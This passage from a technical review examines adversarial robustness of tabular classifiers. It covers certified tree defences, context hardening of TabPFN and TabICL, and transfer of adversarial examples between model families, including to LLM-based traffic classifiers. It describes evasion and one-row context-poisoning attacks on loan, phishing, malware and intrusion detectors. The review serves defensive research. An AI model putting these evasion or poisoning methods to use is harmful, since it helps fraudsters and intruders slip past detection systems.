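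Budgets under different norms are not comparable. Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1. Changing ten features by 0.3 each stays within an L∞ budget of 0.3 but has an L1 size of 3, far beyond any L1 certificate in the table. An L1 radius of 1 covers almost any change to a single feature, whereas an L∞ radius of 0.3 covers only changes of up to 0.3. An L1 certificate therefore suits a fraudster who can falsify one or two entries, and an L∞ certificate suits small errors or adjustments throughout a row.

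Under the same norm, robust boosting withstands much larger changes than large-spread forests do. Both studies used images of the digits 2 and 6. The boosted trees of Andriushchenko and Hein had a clean accuracy of 99.3% and a robust accuracy of 96.2% at ε = 0.3, and the simple sum certified 95.9%. The large-spread forest of 101 trees had a clean accuracy of 99% and a robust accuracy of 94% at k = 0.015, which is one twentieth of the budget if both studies scaled the pixels in the same way. A large-spread forest could hardly handle 0.3, because thresholds on the same feature would have to be more than 0.6 apart. Its advantages are that its robustness can be checked exactly for every row and that the norm can be chosen after training.

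None of these methods accounts for rules that link features, so their certificates remain valid but may understate how safe a model is. The methods of Andriushchenko and Hein, and of Calzavara and colleagues, also assume the attacker has access to every feature.

That last assumption can matter more than the choice of defence. Zaro certified nearly all attack flows for an unhardened random forest and XGBoost model when the attacker could change only about half of the features. When Zaro trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic, the strongest attack at budgets up to 0.2 left detection at 98.5% for the forest and 98.2% for XGBoost. On a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the figures were 99.8% and 99.1%. These additional tests ran attacks but did not compute certificates. Together, the results suggest that a defender should work out which features an attacker can really change,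 and test the ordinary model under those limits, before giving up accuracy for a hardened one.

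## Can tabular foundation models be hardened?

A tabular foundation model learns about a table from its context rows, so a defender can change either the model's weights or the context. Djilani and colleagues tried both approaches on TabPFNv2 and TabICL. Under CAA, changing the context raised TabPFNv2's detection of bad loans from 9.0% to 41.2%, while changing the weights raised it only to 12.0%.

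Without a defence, the two models are about as easy to fool as boosted trees. The CAA attack cuts TabICL's detection of bad loans from 59.6% to 10.2%, and XGBoost's from 67.9% to 10.3%.

### Changing the weights and changing the context

Adversarial fine-tuning adapts ordinary adversarial training to a model that needs a context:

1. Divide the labelled rows into groups. Use one group as queries and the others as context.
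2. Attack the queries and leave the context as it is.
3. Compute the loss on the altered queries, using their true labels, and update the weights to lower it.
4. Do the same with each of the other groups as queries, then form new groups and start again, for up to 20 rounds.

The model then makes its predictions with the new weights and the original context.

Adversarial in-context learning never touches the weights:

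1. Make a working copy of the context and divide it into five groups.
2. Take the original rows of one group and attack them as if they were queries, with the other four groups of the working copy as context.
3. Put the altered rows into the working copy, with their true labels, in place of that group's previous rows. A mask can exempt some rows from alteration.
4. Do the same for the other groups, then regroup and start again, for up to 20 rounds.

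Every attack starts from the original rows, so no context row ends up more than ε from its original values. Later attacks run against a context that already contains altered rows, much as ordinary adversarial training always attacks the latest weights. At prediction time, the model uses the final altered context instead of the original.

The two methods take about the same time. With CAPGD as the training attack, hardening TabPFNv2 took about two hours on LCLD and more than five and a half hours on WIDS. The user therefore loses one of the main advantages of a foundation model, that it needs no training on a new table. A lender who regularly adds recent loans to the context would presumably have to harden those too.

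### Why altered context rows can help

Suppose a model classifies each query by a weighted vote of its context rows, and a row's weight falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every 0.1 of distance from the query. The data has one feature, on a scale from 0 to 1. The context has good loans at 0.2 and 0.3 and bad loans at 0.7 and 0.8, and an attacker can move a query by up to 0.25. To harden the model, the defender attacks the context row at 0.7, moving it to 0.45 but keeping its label, "default".

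| Query | Predicted risk of default, original context | Predicted risk, hardened context |
|---|---|---|
| Bad loan at 0.65, unaltered | 95% | 90% |
| The same loan, moved to 0.40 | 12% | 55% |
| Good loan at 0.40, unaltered | 12% | 55% |

The altered loan now lands next to a row labelled "default", so the attack fails. But an honest applicant at 0.40 gets the same score, so the defence could also raise false alarms.

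Real models learn their own measure of similarity, but TabPFNv2's behavior is fairly close to voting. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that a vote weighted by the attention in one late layer gives probabilities that correlate at 0.89 with the model's own. Making those attention weights equal reduced accuracy from 87% to 49%. TabICL behaves more as if it compared the query with the average of each class.

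A single context row can change the predictions of both kinds of model. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) added one exact copy of a query row, with the wrong label, to contexts of up to 2,400 rows. The added row flipped 65% of TabPFN-3.5's correct predictions and 53% of TabICLv2's. A copy with the true label flipped almost none. This is a poisoning attack, but context hardening relies on the same sensitivity to nearby labelled rows.

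### What hardening achieved

The next table gives robust accuracy under CAA, again only for the class an attacker wants to escape. The column headings name the attack that generated the altered rows during hardening.

| Model and dataset | No defence | Fine-tuning, CAPGD | Fine-tuning, CAA | Context, CAPGD | Context, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, LCLD | 9.0% | 12.8% | 12.0% | 14.7% | 41.2% |
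| TabPFNv2, URL | 25.2% | 31.8% | 31.2% | 25.9% | 69.4% |
| TabPFNv2, WIDS | 30.8% | 25.7% | 31.1% | 42.5% | 51.5% |
| TabICL, LCLD | 10.2% | 4.3% | 20.4% | 20.8% | 39.6% |
| TabICL, URL | 20.2% | 16.8% | 22.6% | 31.0% | 75.6% |
| TabICL, WIDS | 30.5% | 14.8% | 32.2% | 50.3% | 54.7% |

Context hardening with CAA has the highest score in all six rows and leads by a wide margin in five. On URL, TabPFNv2 does better after either kind of fine-tuning than with a context hardened by CAPGD, which is an exception to Djilani and colleagues' claim that context hardening beats fine-tuning in all cases.

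The gains do not come from flagging more rows, so the danger in the example above hardly arises on these datasets. Accuracy and recall on unaltered data imply that context hardening with CAA raises the false-alarm rate by about one percentage point or less on LCLD, and from about 4% to 6% on URL. On WIDS, the rate rises by less than a point for TabPFNv2 and from about 16% to 18% for TabICL.

CAPGD alone is a poor attack for hardening a context and an even worse one for testing it. With a context hardened by CAPGD, TabPFNv2 detects 94.7% of phishing addresses when attacked with CAPGD but only 25.9% under CAA, about the same as with no defence. The altered context rows apparently protect against the adversarial examples that the gradient attack finds but not those that MOEVA's genetic search finds. MOEVA needs only the model's outputs, so someone who uses a foundation model through an online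 service, without access to its gradients, could in principle harden a context with it, though Djilani and colleagues did not test this.

Even the best figures could fall under a longer search. On URL, raising the number of generations from 50 to 200 cut the robust accuracy of both undefended models by more than half. Djilani and colleagues did not repeat this test on the hardened models.

Fine-tuning's weak result may partly reflect its settings. The study reports only one initial learning rate, one millionth, so a different rate or a longer run might work better. Fine-tuning did change the models, sometimes for the worse. With CAPGD, it lowered TabICL's detection of unaltered WIDS deaths from 75.5% to 54.6%.

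### Comparison with ordinary networks

Djilani and colleagues compared the hardened models with adversarially trained networks from the tabular benchmark. They also added HELOC, a dataset of homeowners' credit histories used to predict whether an applicant will pay on time over two years.

| Model, robust accuracy under CAA | LCLD | URL | WIDS | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 63.0% | 52.3% | 66.6% | 24.5% |
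| TabTransformer | 69.9% | 52.9% | 65.2% | 2.4% |
| VIME | 10.2% | 67.8% | 52.3% | 10.2% |
| STG | 13.4% | 89.8% | 45.1% | 15.1% |
| TabNet | 0.0% | 91.8% | 58.5% | 100.0% |
| TabPFNv2, hardened context | 41.2% | 69.4% | 51.5% | 35.4% |
| TabICL, hardened context | 39.6% | 75.6% | 54.7% | 40.8% |

(The introduction to the study credits STG with 81.5% on LCLD, but the detailed results give 13.4%. The higher figure probably belongs to an STG model trained with synthetic data as well, since the benchmark reports 81.2% for one with CTGAN rows.)

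Setting aside TabNet, which predicts the same class for every applicant, both foundation models beat all the other networks on HELOC. On URL, only STG and TabNet score higher than hardened TabICL, but they wrongly flag 22% and 59% of legitimate addresses. Hardened TabICL is therefore the strongest model on URL with a low false-alarm rate.

RLN and TabTransformer are clearly better on LCLD and WIDS. On LCLD, part of their lead comes from flagging more loans even without an attack, but they also resist the attack better. Under attack, RLN still catches 90% of the bad loans it detects without one, compared with 68% for hardened TabPFNv2.

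The models also learned from very different amounts of data. LCLD has 915,000 training loans, and the foundation models were given at most 10,000 of them. TabICL's stated limit is 500,000 rows, but Djilani and colleagues could not get it to work beyond 10,000. More context would not necessarily help. When they increased the undefended models' context from 1,000 to 10,000 rows, robust accuracy mostly changed little, but TabPFNv2's fell sharply on LCLD.

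The test of the hardened contexts is demanding because the training attacks used a budget of ε = 0.3 and the test attacks used ε = 0.5, on the reasoning that an attacker may have a larger budget than the defender. The altered context rows therefore cover only part of the region the attacker can reach. The study does not test a defence at ε = 0.5, which might do better or might raise more false alarms.

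### What the convergence proof requires

Djilani and colleagues also prove that context hardening converges, meaning that the context eventually stops changing and the gradient of the robust loss on held-out rows goes to zero. This does not guarantee that the final loss is low. The proof needs five assumptions. Two are fairly harmless, namely that the context stays within fixed limits and that the held-out rows come from the same distribution as the test rows, but the other three are harder to accept.

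The robust loss has to be smooth. Djilani and colleagues observed numerical instability in the network and acknowledge that this assumption may fail.

The assumption is that replacing a row with its attacked version lowers the robust loss on held-out rows, on average, by at least a fixed multiple of the squared size of the change. This largely assumes that the defence works, which is what a defender would want to know. In the voting example, the altered row helps with bad loans near 0.40 but hurts good loans there, so the overall effect depends on how many of each there are. Djilani and colleagues suggest enforcing the assumption by checking the loss after each replacement and retrying with a smaller step if it has not fallen, but their published algorithm does not include this check.

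The steps also have to shrink as training proceeds. Djilani and colleagues say an adaptive attack such as CAPGD ensures this, but CAPGD shrinks its steps only within each attack and starts the next one with large steps again.

Finally, the proof covers a procedure that moves one row at a time from its current position, while the algorithm replaces a whole group of rows and restarts each attack from the original rows. The evidence for context hardening is therefore experimental.

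### Hardening once, before the model sees any table

A model's maker could instead use adversarial training during pre-training, so that users could get robust predictions from ordinary context rows. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves that this works in a simple setting, using a transformer with a simplified, linear form of attention. In every task, the two classes are mirror-image clouds of points, and tasks differ only in how the clouds are rotated.

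For uncorrelated features, the best classifier under attack gives feature i the weight

wᵢ = μᵢ / (λᵢ + τ)

where μᵢ is the feature's mean in the positive class, λᵢ is its variance, and τ is zero without an attack and grows with the budget. Suppose one feature has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. Both separate the classes equally well, but an attacker can erase the signal in the second by moving it only 0.1. Without an attack, the best weights are 1 and 10. Under an L2 budget of about 0.51, τ is 1 and the weights become 0.50 and 0.10, so the classifier relies mostly on the feature that is harder to disguise.

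With adversarial pre-training and enough layers, the transformer's error under attack approaches the lowest any classifier could achieve as the numbers of pre-training tasks and context rows grow. With ordinary pre-training, a gap remains however much data the model gets, unless all the informative directions have the same variance. Here too, robustness can reduce accuracy on unaltered rows, and it requires more context rows, the number of which grows with the square root of the number of features.

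Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with standard attention on images. On Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, adversarial pre-training raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. Tables would be harder because they differ from one another in far more than a rotation. The model's developer also cannot know in advance which columns an attacker will control or which rules will link them.

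### Newer models and other kinds of robustness

The models that Djilani and colleagues hardened are now old. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a review, lists row limits of 10,000 for TabPFNv2, 50,000 for TabPFN-2.5 and a million for TabPFN-3. Prior Labs says TabPFN-3 can handle a million rows at 200 features, so all the LCLD training loans would fit. Hardening the model on all of them would take much more computation, since 20 rounds would require more than 18 million attacks instead of 200,000.

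Prior Labs have since made TabPFN-3.5 the default version. There seem to be no published evasion tests of TabPFN-3 or TabPFN-3.5, with or without a defence.

Nassiri and colleagues ran the one test of TabPFN-2.5 without a defence. They attacked it on two sets of network traffic, using examples built on a substitute neural network, and compared the attack with random noise of the same maximum size. On N-BaIoT, which contains traffic from household devices, the share of correct predictions that changed was up to 54 percentage points higher under attack than under noise. XGBoost did about as badly, with a difference of up to 52 points. On the other dataset, CIC-IDS2017, noise of the largest size tested fooled TabICL almost as often as the attack did.

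Several other studies use the word "robust" for different properties:

- Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, added irrelevant columns and up to 35% wrong labels to synthetic data, and TabPFN's AUC stayed high. Nobody chose these errors to cause a wrong prediction.
- Peroni, Le and Sheinin (2025), in *Robust Tabular Foundation Models*, trained TabPFNv2 further on the kinds of synthetic table where it trailed other models most. This raised ordinary accuracy, and they did not test altered queries.
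- Prior Labs' *Add v3 OOD checkpoints + README rows* describes versions of TabPFN-3 for data unlike the context. They have the same weights as the standard model and differ only in how they rescale the inputs.

Context hardening also assumes that only the defender can write to the context. Nassiri and colleagues gave ten of 2,000 context rows an artificial pattern and the label "benign". Attack traffic with the same pattern then passed as benign 96% of the time with TabPFN-2.5 and more than 99% with TabICL. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) had some success with adversarial training against altered context rows, but their models were small transformers that learn linear regression. Alparslan recommends controlling who can write to the source of the context, recording which rows each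 prediction used, and checking the context before each prediction. Djilani and colleagues expect that context hardening could also help against poisoning, but they have not tested it.

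## Do adversarial examples made on one kind of model fool another?

An attacker who can't see a lender's model can alter an application until it fools a surrogate model, then submit it to the lender. This often works, but success depends heavily on which model is the surrogate and which is the target. Djilani and colleagues tested this on the LCLD loan dataset using the CAA attack. XGBoost detected 10.2% of bad loans when the examples were made on VIME, a neural network, about the same as under a direct attack (10.3%). VIME detected 50.7% when the examples were made on XGBoost, compared with 2.8% under a direct attack.

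### Measuring transfer

The transfer rate is the share of a target's correct predictions that the examples overturn:

transfer rate = (accuracy without an attack − accuracy on the transferred examples) / accuracy without an attack

For VIME's examples against XGBoost, this is (67.9 − 10.2) / 67.9, or 85%. In the other direction it is 24%.

Accuracy under attack is misleading without the target's ordinary error rate. On WIDS, examples made on STG reduce the share of deaths detected from 49.3% to 47.2% for a random forest and from 79.7% to 72.4% for TabNet. The attack transfers more often to TabNet (9%) than to the forest (4%), although the forest detects fewer deaths under attack.

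Studies calculate transfer rates differently. Some count every adversarial example that the target model misclassifies, including those made from rows it misclassified before the attack. Others count only examples made from rows that the target, or both models, originally classified correctly.

### The first results

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, made the first broad comparison, using images of handwritten digits. They trained a deep network, logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, then tested the adversarial examples made on each model against all five. The decision tree was the most vulnerable, misclassifying between 47% and 89% of the examples, depending on the model they were made on, while the deep network misclassified between 1% and 38%. A majority vote of the five models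 still misclassified up to 44% of the examples, so combining different kinds of model gave only partial protection.

The experiment provides less evidence about trees as surrogates, because Papernot and colleagues could not match the size of the changes made using the tree to those made using the other models. The tree's changes were about eleven times smaller, and examples with such small changes would probably transfer badly whatever model they came from.

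The first transfer rate for tabular data came from *Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples* (Moore, Hammerla and Watkins, 2019), a study of how to tell rejected loan applicants what they would have to change to be accepted. The researchers searched for such changes on a small neural network, using a German dataset of 1,000 applicants, and then tested them on a random forest. Among applicants on whom the two models had agreed, 86.1% of the changed applications also flipped the forest's decision.

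This high rate may not measure vulnerability, because the method, CADEX, limits how many features change but not how much they change. One rejected applicant would have got the loan with several years in her job instead of less than one, and with a used car instead of a new one. Someone with those details may really be a better risk, in which case the forest's new prediction would be correct.

Mathov, Levy and colleagues (2020), in *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*, found much lower transfer rates. They made examples on a neural network, changing between two and five features on average, and tried them on three kinds of tree model. Each table cell gives two figures for the share that transferred, the first when the attack chose features by the neural network's gradient and the second when it chose them by their importance to the target tree model.

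| Dataset | LightGBM (boosted trees) | Random forest | Single tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| HomeCredit (loan default) | 38.3 → 44.3% | 35.9 → 42.2% | 38.2 → 47.5% |
| Intensive care (survival) | 27.0 → 36.3% | 20.4 → 36.3% | 23.6 → 60.5% |
| Airbnb (price of lodging) | 14.4 → 29.8% | 18.8 → 32.9% | 21.4 → 31.5% |

Transfer rose in every case when the attacker knew which features the target relied on. Mathov and colleagues do not give the targets' error rates on unaltered rows, so ordinary errors may account for part of these percentages.

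### Nine models against one another

Djilani and colleagues ran the most complete test on tabular data. They used CAA to make adversarial examples against nine undefended models (five neural networks, two tree ensembles and two foundation models), then tried each set on all nine. The next table shows the share of bad loans on LCLD that each target still detected. Each row is a surrogate, the model used to make the examples, and each column is a target, so the diagonal shows direct attacks.

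| Examples made on | RLN | STG | TabNet | TabTransformer | VIME | TabPFNv2 | TabICL | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 68.1 | 66.0 | 67.5 | 70.2 | 67.1 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 64.6 | 67.9 |
| RLN | 0.0 | 63.7 | 5.5 | 14.1 | 7.9 | 19.9 | 22.6 | 7.8 | 11.8 |
| STG | 58.0 | 52.6 | 58.9 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 52.1 | 52.2 | 55.4 | 58.5 |
| TabNet | 12.3 | 65.1 | 0.3 | 52.1 | 47.2 | 30.1 | 32.7 | 28.1 | 24.2 |
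| TabTransformer | 8.4 | 59.8 | 13.8 | 5.6 | 20.5 | 11.7 | 13.9 | 21.3 | 29.1 |
| VIME | 7.6 | 62.1 | 9.3 | 14.1 | 2.8 | 9.9 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 10.2 |
| TabPFNv2 | 24.7 | 65.0 | 30.4 | 50.2 | 47.5 | 9.2 | 22.7 | 30.8 | 32.7 |
| TabICL | 32.9 | 65.0 | 41.5 | 56.1 | 55.5 | 26.0 | 10.1 | 34.8 | 36.8 |
| Random forest | 40.3 | 63.8 | 45.8 | 53.1 | 53.4 | 34.6 | 35.8 | 27.5 | 42.1 |
| XGBoost | 30.3 | 63.8 | 37.0 | 51.1 | 50.7 | 28.8 | 29.7 | 39.2 | 10.3 |

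Adversarial examples made on VIME and RLN transfer best, fooling every other model except STG most of the time. Those made on the random forest are much less effective and leave VIME at 53.4%.

The results vary greatly between datasets. On URL, adversarial examples made on VIME lower the random forest's detection of phishing addresses from 95.9% to 80.5%. On WIDS, examples made on TabNet damage the forest most, cutting its detection rate from 49.3% to 11.9%, while TabNet still detects 70.6% when attacked with examples made on the forest. Some examples raise the target's detection rate. VIME detects 92.5% of unaltered phishing addresses and 93.8% of those altered using TabPFNv2.

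Averaging the transfer rates by model family makes the pattern easier to see.

| Surrogate → target | LCLD | URL | WIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network → tree ensemble | 62% | 24% | 20% |
| Tree ensemble → neural network | 28% | 14% | 5% |
| Neural network → another neural network | 48% | 31% | 10% |
| Tree ensemble → the other tree ensemble | 39% | 27% | 21% |
| Neural network → foundation model | 57% | 36% | 14% |
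| Foundation model → neural network | 31% | 15% | 10% |
| Tree ensemble → foundation model | 46% | 30% | 18% |
| Foundation model → tree ensemble | 49% | 27% | 36% |
| Foundation model → the other foundation model | 59% | 30% | 27% |

On all three datasets, adversarial examples transfer more easily from neural networks to trees than the reverse. Sharing a model family does not guarantee transfer. On LCLD, a neural network is on average a better surrogate for XGBoost than a random forest is, even though XGBoost and random forests are both tree models.

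### How much of the asymmetry is real

Trees may look like poor surrogates partly because the attack on them fails more often. Simonetto and colleagues say that CAA returns a row unchanged if the model already misclassifies it or if the attack finds no valid adversarial example. The WIDS forest misses about half of the deaths before any attack, so about half of its "examples" would be unchanged rows.

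The matrix fits this account, since in all 216 pairings of two different models, the target loses fewer percentage points than the surrogate lost under direct attack. Dividing the target's loss by the surrogate's gives a rough estimate of what share of the successful examples transfer. By this measure, STG is a good surrogate on LCLD. CAA flips STG's prediction on only about 13% of the bad loans, but an estimated 55% to 81% of those examples also fool the other models, depending on the model.

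The same correction narrows the gap between trees and neural networks but doesn't close it. On LCLD, about 73% of the successful examples made on neural networks transfer to trees, and 41% transfer from trees to neural networks. The figures are 37% and 22% on URL, and 40% and 10% on WIDS.

The type of attack could explain some of the remaining gap. On trees, CAA can use only its genetic search, MOEVA, whose objectives include keeping the change small. A slightly changed row may barely cross the surrogate's decision boundary and still be on the correct side of the target's.

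TabPFNv2 offers a partial check, because most of its examples on LCLD came from the gradient attack. Their average transfer rate to the five networks was 36%, closer to the 28% for trees than to the 48% between networks. The missing gradient attack therefore probably does not explain the whole difference. Running MOEVA alone on every surrogate would settle the question, but Djilani and colleagues do not report doing this.

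Transferred examples can also expose weaknesses that a direct attack misses. Under direct attack, the random forest on LCLD still detects 27.5% of bad loans. It detects only 6.5% when the examples are made on VIME and 7.8% when they are made on RLN, so the direct attack overstated its robustness by at least 21 percentage points. The same happens in seven pairings across the matrix, always with a tree ensemble or TabICL as the target. A tester who has only a search-based attack for a model should therefore also try examples made on neural networks.

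### Foundation models as surrogates

A foundation model is a convenient surrogate because the attacker only has to give it some labelled rows as context. On WIDS, the two foundation models are the best surrogates for attacking XGBoost. Examples made on TabICL cut XGBoost's detection from 80.4% to 56.7%, while those made on the random forest cut it to 72.3%. On LCLD, examples made on RLN and VIME are far more effective against trees than those made on either foundation model.

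The WIDS results also show an unexpected difference between TabNet and the other four networks. Examples made on trees and foundation models have transfer rates of 11% to 41% against TabNet, but less than 8% against each of the others. TabNet chooses which features to use in a series of steps, somewhat as a tree does, and TabICL's developers used XGBoost to generate some of its pre-training tables. These similarities might explain why TabNet, trees and foundation models group together, though nobody has tested this.

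An attacker may know that a company uses TabPFNv2 without knowing which rows it supplies as context. Djilani and colleagues made adversarial examples on the same foundation model with three contexts: a tenth of the target's context rows, a fresh sample of 10,000 rows from the same training data, and the target's exact context. The table shows the share of the attacked class that the target still detected.

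| Target and dataset | No attack | A tenth of the context | Fresh sample | Exact context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, LCLD | 59.6% | 46.0% | 32.6% | 9.2% |
| TabICL, LCLD | 59.6% | 43.4% | 27.9% | 10.1% |
| TabPFNv2, URL | 97.0% | 62.2% | not tested | 25.4% |
| TabICL, URL | 96.7% | 53.5% | not tested | 20.3% |
| TabPFNv2, WIDS | 70.5% | 36.9% | 35.4% | 30.8% |
| TabICL, WIDS | 75.5% | 50.4% | 40.3% | 30.5% |

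Knowing the exact context helps the attacker most in every row. Djilani and colleagues write that a fresh sample works better than the exact context on LCLD, but their figures show the opposite. For TabPFNv2 on WIDS, a tenth of the context works almost as well. Results with partial knowledge have standard deviations of up to 12 percentage points between runs.

On LCLD, keeping the context secret seems to help only against an attacker who uses the same foundation model. Adversarial examples made on VIME leave TabPFNv2 at 9.9% and TabICL at 8.8%, about as low as an attack with the exact context. On this dataset, a well-chosen neural network is a better surrogate than the target's own model with different context rows.

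### Transfer to defended models

Simonetto and colleagues (2023) tested whether adversarial examples transfer between TabTransformer, RLN and VIME, with and without adversarially training the target model. They gave the attacker the target's full training set, a tenth of it, or only other rows from the same source.

Without a defence, all three networks were vulnerable on LCLD and URL, even to an attacker who had none of the target's training rows. Adversarial training stopped the transferred attacks in every case except VIME on LCLD, where it does little against direct attacks either. Among the defended networks on LCLD, TabTransformer resisted transferred attacks best.

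On the CTU botnet data, adversarial examples did not transfer to any network, defended or not. They failed even against the undefended VIME, which direct attacks often fool.

The attacker also had to know the domain constraints. Otherwise, transferred examples had no effect on defended or undefended networks, because rows that violated the constraints counted as failed attacks. A company gets this protection only if its own system checks incoming rows in the same way.

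These tests support adversarial training against an attacker whose surrogate model was trained normally. They don't cover an attacker who expects the defence and trains the surrogate adversarially too. Such a surrogate might rely on the same features as the defended target, so adversarial examples made on it could transfer better.

*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) reports a small test of a defended tree ensemble. Li trained LightGBM on data with a 25% share of adversarial examples, then attacked it with examples made on XGBoost. The attacks succeeded 97% to 100% less often on two traffic datasets, and performance on unaltered traffic did not fall. The description suggests that the adversarial training examples were also made on XGBoost. If so, LightGBM may have learned to recognise the changes produced using that model.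 Attack examples made on a different model would be a better test.

### One step or ten against a malware detector

An attack that is stronger on the surrogate model does not necessarily transfer better. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, with ten steps of PGD. They made examples on a small neural network, the surrogate, and tested them on a random forest that classifies Windows programs as malware or harmless from 30 features. The forest misclassified a larger share of the FGSM examples at all eight perturbation budgets, reaching 52.9% for FGSM and 45.2% for PGD.

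These figures include the forest's ordinary errors (11.8%). At a budget of 0.15 standard deviations per feature, where FGSM did best, the transfer rates as defined above are 47% for FGSM and 36% for PGD. The altered feature values may not correspond to any working program, so neither rate measures what a malware author could achieve.

Alevcan and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting. They argue that a ten-step attack fits the example to peculiarities of the surrogate's boundary, while a one-step attack follows a general direction that also fools the forest. Two details weaken this explanation.

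PGD's changes were 21% smaller than FGSM's on average. FGSM moves every feature by the full budget, whereas PGD can move some by less. Comparing the attacks at equal L2 distance, by interpolating between the published budgets, reduces FGSM's average lead from about six percentage points to about three, so the size of the changes accounts for roughly half of the lead.

Overfitting should also make PGD better than FGSM on the surrogate itself. Alevcan and colleagues report the ratio of success on the forest to success on the surrogate. Dividing success on the forest by this ratio gives a success rate on the surrogate of about 66% for both attacks at every budget from 0.01 to 0.20. If that is correct, PGD had no advantage on the surrogate. But a constant rate is hard to believe when the budget increases twentyfold, and a plot in the same study apparently shows success on the surrogate rising.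 The ratios may all use one fixed denominator.

### Language models that read network traffic

Some researchers now classify network traffic by writing each record as text and asking a large language model for the label. Li tested whether adversarial examples made on XGBoost fool these classifiers. The attacker could change only features that the sender controls, between 14 and 27 per dataset. The table shows transfer rates for the attack that estimates gradients, averaged over five budgets and counting only records that the target had classified correctly.

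| Dataset | Language models, average | LightGBM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 28.6% | 32.0% | 0.9% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 29.3% | 32.7% | 6.4% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 69.1% | 47.8% | 22.2% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 54.0% | 7.5% | 1.4% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 30.8% | 44.1% | 3.9% |

The neural network resists the adversarial examples best on every dataset. Li warns that this is probably because examples made on trees transfer poorly to neural networks, not because the network is truly robust. This agrees with the asymmetry that Djilani and colleagues found.

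The choice of surrogate made little difference against the language models. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, examples made on XGBoost succeeded 50.1% of the time, those made on a neural network 49.6% and those made on logistic regression 50.5%. Examples from all three surrogates may exploit the same weaknesses.

In a control experiment on RT-IoT2022, random changes fooled one language model 45.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for changes of the same maximum size guided by XGBoost, the surrogate model. This suggests that about three quarters of the apparent transfer needed no surrogate. When Li wrote the records in JSON, a different text format, random changes succeeded slightly more often than guided ones. The maximum size of the changes also had little effect. On the same dataset, the average success rate was 46.6% when each feature could move by 1% of its range and 58.3%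 when it could move by 50%.

The language models may simply be reacting to unfamiliar numbers, such as a packet count that the attack has changed from a whole number to a decimal. On NSL-KDD, rounding such values back to whole numbers reduced the success rate by about a quarter at the larger budgets. The gradient estimates may also contain little information, as they did when ZOO attacked XGBoost. Where an estimate is zero, the attack leaves that feature at its random starting value.

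### Why examples transfer

The simplest explanation for transfer is that models trained on the same task use the same features. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed a version of this for images in 2019, arguing that some patterns predict the label well but are easy to change. Different models learn these patterns, so an attacker who alters them fools all of those models. This explanation doesn't depend on gradients, so it can apply to trees both as surrogates and as targets.

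Two results fit the idea that adversarial examples transfer better when they alter features the target model uses. Transfer to trees rose when Mathov and colleagues chose to alter features that mattered to the target. STG, which learns to discard features, loses little accuracy on examples made on other models, perhaps because those examples alter features it ignores.

The number of features could also explain why transfer varies between datasets. Transfer is most common on LCLD, where an attacker can change only nine of 28 features, so attacks on different models have to use the same few columns. Average rates are lower on URL, with 63 features, and mostly lower still on WIDS, with 186. On CTU, with 756, Simonetto and colleagues found no transfer. But four datasets are too few to separate the effect of feature count from other differences. For example, the LCLD models are also the least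 accurate, so many bad loans may lie close to every model's decision boundary.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* gives a more mathematical account. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies three influences: the size of the target's gradients, how well the surrogate's gradients align with them, and how complex the surrogate is. The first two follow from a short calculation. If the attacker moves a row a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, then

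increase in the target's loss ≈ ε · cos θ · (size of the target's gradient)

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The alignment, cos θ, is the same in both directions, but transfer need not be.

Suppose model A scores a row as x₁, model B scores it as x₁ + x₂, and a positive score is correct. The row is (0.22, 0.05), and an attacker can move it by at most 0.3 in L2 distance. The best attack on A lowers x₁ by 0.3, while the best attack on B lowers each feature by about 0.21.

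| | Original score | After the attack on A | After the attack on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.22 | −0.08 | 0.01 |
| Model B | 0.27 | −0.03 | −0.15 |

The example made on A fools both models, but the one made on B fools only B. The angle between the gradients is 45 degrees whichever model the example is made on. A's example lowers B's score more than B's example lowers A's because B has the larger gradient. The decision changes only if the drop exceeds the original score. On LCLD, STG resembles model A. Few attacks made on other models fool it, but successful attacks made on it usually fool other models too.

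This calculation can apply to neural networks and foundation models but not directly to trees. A tree ensemble's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so according to the formula, no small change should have any effect. Yet adversarial examples made on VIME overturn 90% of the random forest's correct predictions on LCLD. For a tree target, the calculation would have to replace the size of the gradient with the total jump in output as the row crosses thresholds, which depends on the whole path rather than the slope at its start.

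Instead of alignment, Li measures the share of records on which surrogate and target give the same prediction, which can be done for any model. This agreement doesn't predict transfer between model families. The neural network agreed with XGBoost on 81% to 88% of records and the language models agreed with it on only 25% to 68%, yet the language models were much easier to fool. Even among tree models the link is weak. LightGBM agreed with XGBoost on 93% of records in RT-IoT2022 and 90% in HIKARI-2021, but the transfer rate was 7.5% on RT-IoT2022 and 44.1% on HIKARI-2021.

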